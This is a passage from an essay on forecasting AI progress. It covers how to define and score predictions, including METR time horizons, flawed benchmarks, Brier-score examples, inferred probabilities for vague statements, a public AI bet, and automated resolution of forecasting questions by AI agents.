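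Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their models give different time horizons from METR's and predict success on unseen data better. They also say that METR's chart ends in May 2026. If so, there would be no new figure for scoring a question about 2028.

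Two other well-known tests had flaws. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. A forecast such as "at least 75% on FrontierMath by 2030" now needs to specify the version. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

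OpenAI had audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the test, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up

0.276 × 0.594 = 16%

of the whole test. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. A question with a threshold of 90% would partly have measured whether a system had seen the answers or happened to write its solution the way the checks expected.

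Forecasters can't foresee each of these problems, but a few fallback rules would have covered them all:

- Name the version of the test and the method, for example "Time Horizon 1.1, with cheating counted as failure".
- If the publisher corrects errors, use the corrected version. If it replaces the test with a harder one, keep using the old test for as long as someone runs it.
- If the publisher stops updating the figure or calls it unreliable, use the next indicator on a list written in advance. If none is left, the panel decides.
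- Annul the question only if the panel still can't get enough evidence a year after the deadline.

The question should still be scored if OpenAI pauses voluntarily, because a pause is one of the ways the goal could fail. The separate probability that assumes no long pause requires a definition of a pause, and OpenAI's September figures show why a pause is hard to define. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power that Astra-class models received in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. This would have counted as a major slowdown under a rule based on Astra, but as almost no change under one based on total computing power.

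### Five horizons for one event

Once the event is defined, forecasters should give the probability that it happens within 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 years. This lets readers compare forecasts from people who usually talk about next year with forecasts from people who usually talk about mid-century. The next table uses an invented forecaster and counts years from the end of 2026. The baseline is a constant 10% chance each year that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

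| By the end of | Forecaster | Baseline | Forecaster's Brier score if the event happens in 2030 | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 35% | 19% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2031 | 70% | 41% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 2036 | 85% | 65% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 2051 | 92% | 93% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The baseline would be ahead at the end of 2028, but the forecaster would overtake it when the event happened in 2030, with an average score about half the baseline's. The five rows still count as only one observation. The forecaster also needs to give a probability for OpenAI's own deadline of 31 March 2028, which falls between the first two rows, and might say 20%.

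The curve also commits the forecaster to later views. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the numbers imply that the chance of it happening by the end of 2031 is

(0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 54%

If the forecaster says 30% at that point, they must have learned something besides the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. Asking what it was would help others judge whether the change was reasonable.

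The 10% a year in the table is arbitrary, and a better baseline could use OpenAI's record of meeting such goals. That record has only one entry, the intern goal, and whether it was met is disputed. A common way to avoid extreme estimates from short records is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives the 2028 researcher goal a (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 67% chance if the intern goal counts as met, and (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 33% if it counts as missed.

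For an indicator, extending the trend gives a better baseline. The odds that an agent completes a four-to-eight-hour task without help rose from 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 in March to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 in October, a factor of 3.6 in seven months. If they keep growing at that rate for the 17 months to March 2028, they reach about 12 to 1, or a success rate of 92%. Extending the success rate in a straight line instead gives 88%, so someone who predicts 90% would add little to the trend. The trend may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, and even a 92% success rate on these tasks wouldn't show that agents can complete a month-long project.

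### Scoring a prediction that is already vague

All of this requires someone to ask the right questions before the deadline. For vague predictions already made, a scorer has to infer a probability from the wording. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues describe a method for doing this, developed at MITRE, a US research organization, in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*. They applied it to forecasts in 14 documents about complex political subjects, then scored those forecasts with the same accuracy measures used for precise ones.

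A scorer could get inferred probabilities for AI predictions by showing several people the original passage and asking what probability the author seems to be giving. The readers shouldn't know the outcome, because knowing that a prediction failed could change how confident it sounds to them. They should also set aside their own opinion of the event. The scorer can then use the median of their answers and report the range.

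The range can be wide. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the advice President Kennedy got before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as favorable. The invasion failed, so the chiefs' private estimate gets a Brier score of 0.09. If a reader takes "a fair chance" to mean 60%, the written advice gets 0.36. The higher score is a better measure of the advice Kennedy received, since he never saw the 30%.

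Friedman and colleagues also tested how much accuracy people lose when they use words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics and rounded them to coarser scales, such as the two categories that phrases like "we judge" allow, the three confidence levels (low, moderate and high), and the seven categories in the standard lists of probability words that US intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result held at longer time horizons within the tournament and under different scoring rules, and it didn't depend on forecasts near 0% or 100%.

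To see where the loss comes from, suppose a forecaster correctly believes an event has a 95% chance but can only name a category, and readers take the middle of that category's range as the forecast.

| Scale | Probability readers infer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 95% | 0.048 |
| Seven equal categories | 93% | 0.048 |
| Three equal categories | 83% | 0.061 |
| Two equal categories | 75% | 0.088 |

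Using seven categories barely worsens the score in this case, while using two nearly doubles it. Most public statements about AI use something close to two categories, "will" and "might", so a probability inferred from them can't recover everything the speaker believed.

The outcome may be unclear as well. Suppose readers infer 80% from a prediction, and three of five raters then say that it came true. One fair method is to imagine picking a rater at random and using that person's verdict as the outcome. The expected Brier score is

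0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.28

This has two parts:

0.28 = (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.24

The 0.24 comes from disagreement among the raters, which no forecaster could have avoided. Only the 0.04 measures how far the forecast was from the panel. If the scorer instead counts the majority's verdict as a plain "yes", the ranking of forecasters can reverse.

| Inferred probability | Brier score, majority decides | Expected Brier score, random rater | Part the forecaster could have avoided |
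|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The majority rule favors the 95% forecast because it treats a narrow vote as a definite "yes". If the majority rule was part of the question from the start, the scorer should follow it, because forecasters had the chance to predict the vote. For a vague prediction without such a rule, the split verdict is fairer.

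Five raters is a small sample, though. If they came from a large group of similar people, a three-to-two vote for "yes" would be consistent with anywhere from about 23% to 88% of that group voting "yes". When the vote on an important prediction is close, the scorer should ask more people. The same raters should also judge each reading of the prediction separately, so that disagreement about its meaning isn't mistaken for disagreement about the facts.

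OpenAI's intern goal can serve as a test. Suppose five readers of Altman's post infer probabilities between 40% and 80%, with a median of 60%. The scores below assume that the supervised version counts as met and the version without human help counts as missed.

| Inferred probability | Some tasks, with human help (met) | Most tasks, without help (missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
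| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The score ranges from 0.04 to 0.64. If the scorer had given the two readings equal weight beforehand, the median probability would score 0.26, almost the same as always saying 50%. This goal is therefore not strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders are either good or bad at forecasting.

### Bets and automated resolution

Public bets avoid some of this work because the two sides agree on the terms first. At the end of 2024, Marcus, who had offered Musk such bets, made one with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It covers ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

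The odds give a limit on what each man believes. Brundage breaks even when his chance of winning, p, satisfies

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

p = 20 / 22 = 91%

If Brundage cared only about the money, he must have thought his chance of winning was at least 91%, and Marcus must have thought it was no more than that. But Brundage may also have wanted to draw attention to the subject or support a charity, so a scorer shouldn't record 91% as his forecast. A scorer could easily ask both men for their probabilities.

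A bet also still needs someone to judge the outcome. Three of the ten tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he would lose if the judges rejected all three of these, even if AI could do the other seven. The result may depend more on how the judges understand "good enough" than on any measurement. The bet will also provide only one observation about each man.

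Automated systems, by contrast, can produce hundreds of results but work best on simple questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 14,073 questions from 2,500 short texts, mainly news articles. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, clear and possible to resolve, and 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the final questions and rejected about 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

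The system resolved the questions using three agents that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, it added a fourth that ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The expert who checked 100 of the questions by hand found four errors. In two, the system had given the wrong yes-or-no answer. In the other two, it had answered a question it should have annulled.

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval |
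|---|---|---|
| Questions that need annulment | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Wrong resolutions, including missed annulments | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The missed annulments are the more worrying errors for AI forecasts, because their sources so often change. The system caught only one of the three questions that the expert would have annulled. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. Such a system might accept a time horizon without noting that METR calls it unreliable.

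Even rare resolver errors can spoil the scores of confident forecasters. Suppose someone gives 99% to events that always happen, and the resolver wrongly answers "no" 2% of the time. The average Brier score should be 0.0001, but it comes out at about 0.02, almost entirely because of the resolver's mistakes. Anyone comparing very confident forecasters should therefore first check their worst misses by hand.

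For OpenAI's 2028 goal, an automated system could write and resolve many small questions before then, such as whether the company's next report will show a success rate above 50% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The main questions need the panel because they require judgment about research and access to private records. OpenAI's classifier of task success is also an automated resolver, so outsiders should check a sample of its classifications too. Bosse and colleagues' expert averaged 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for 100. Research tasks would probably take longer to check, but the cost would still be small for a company whose median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day.
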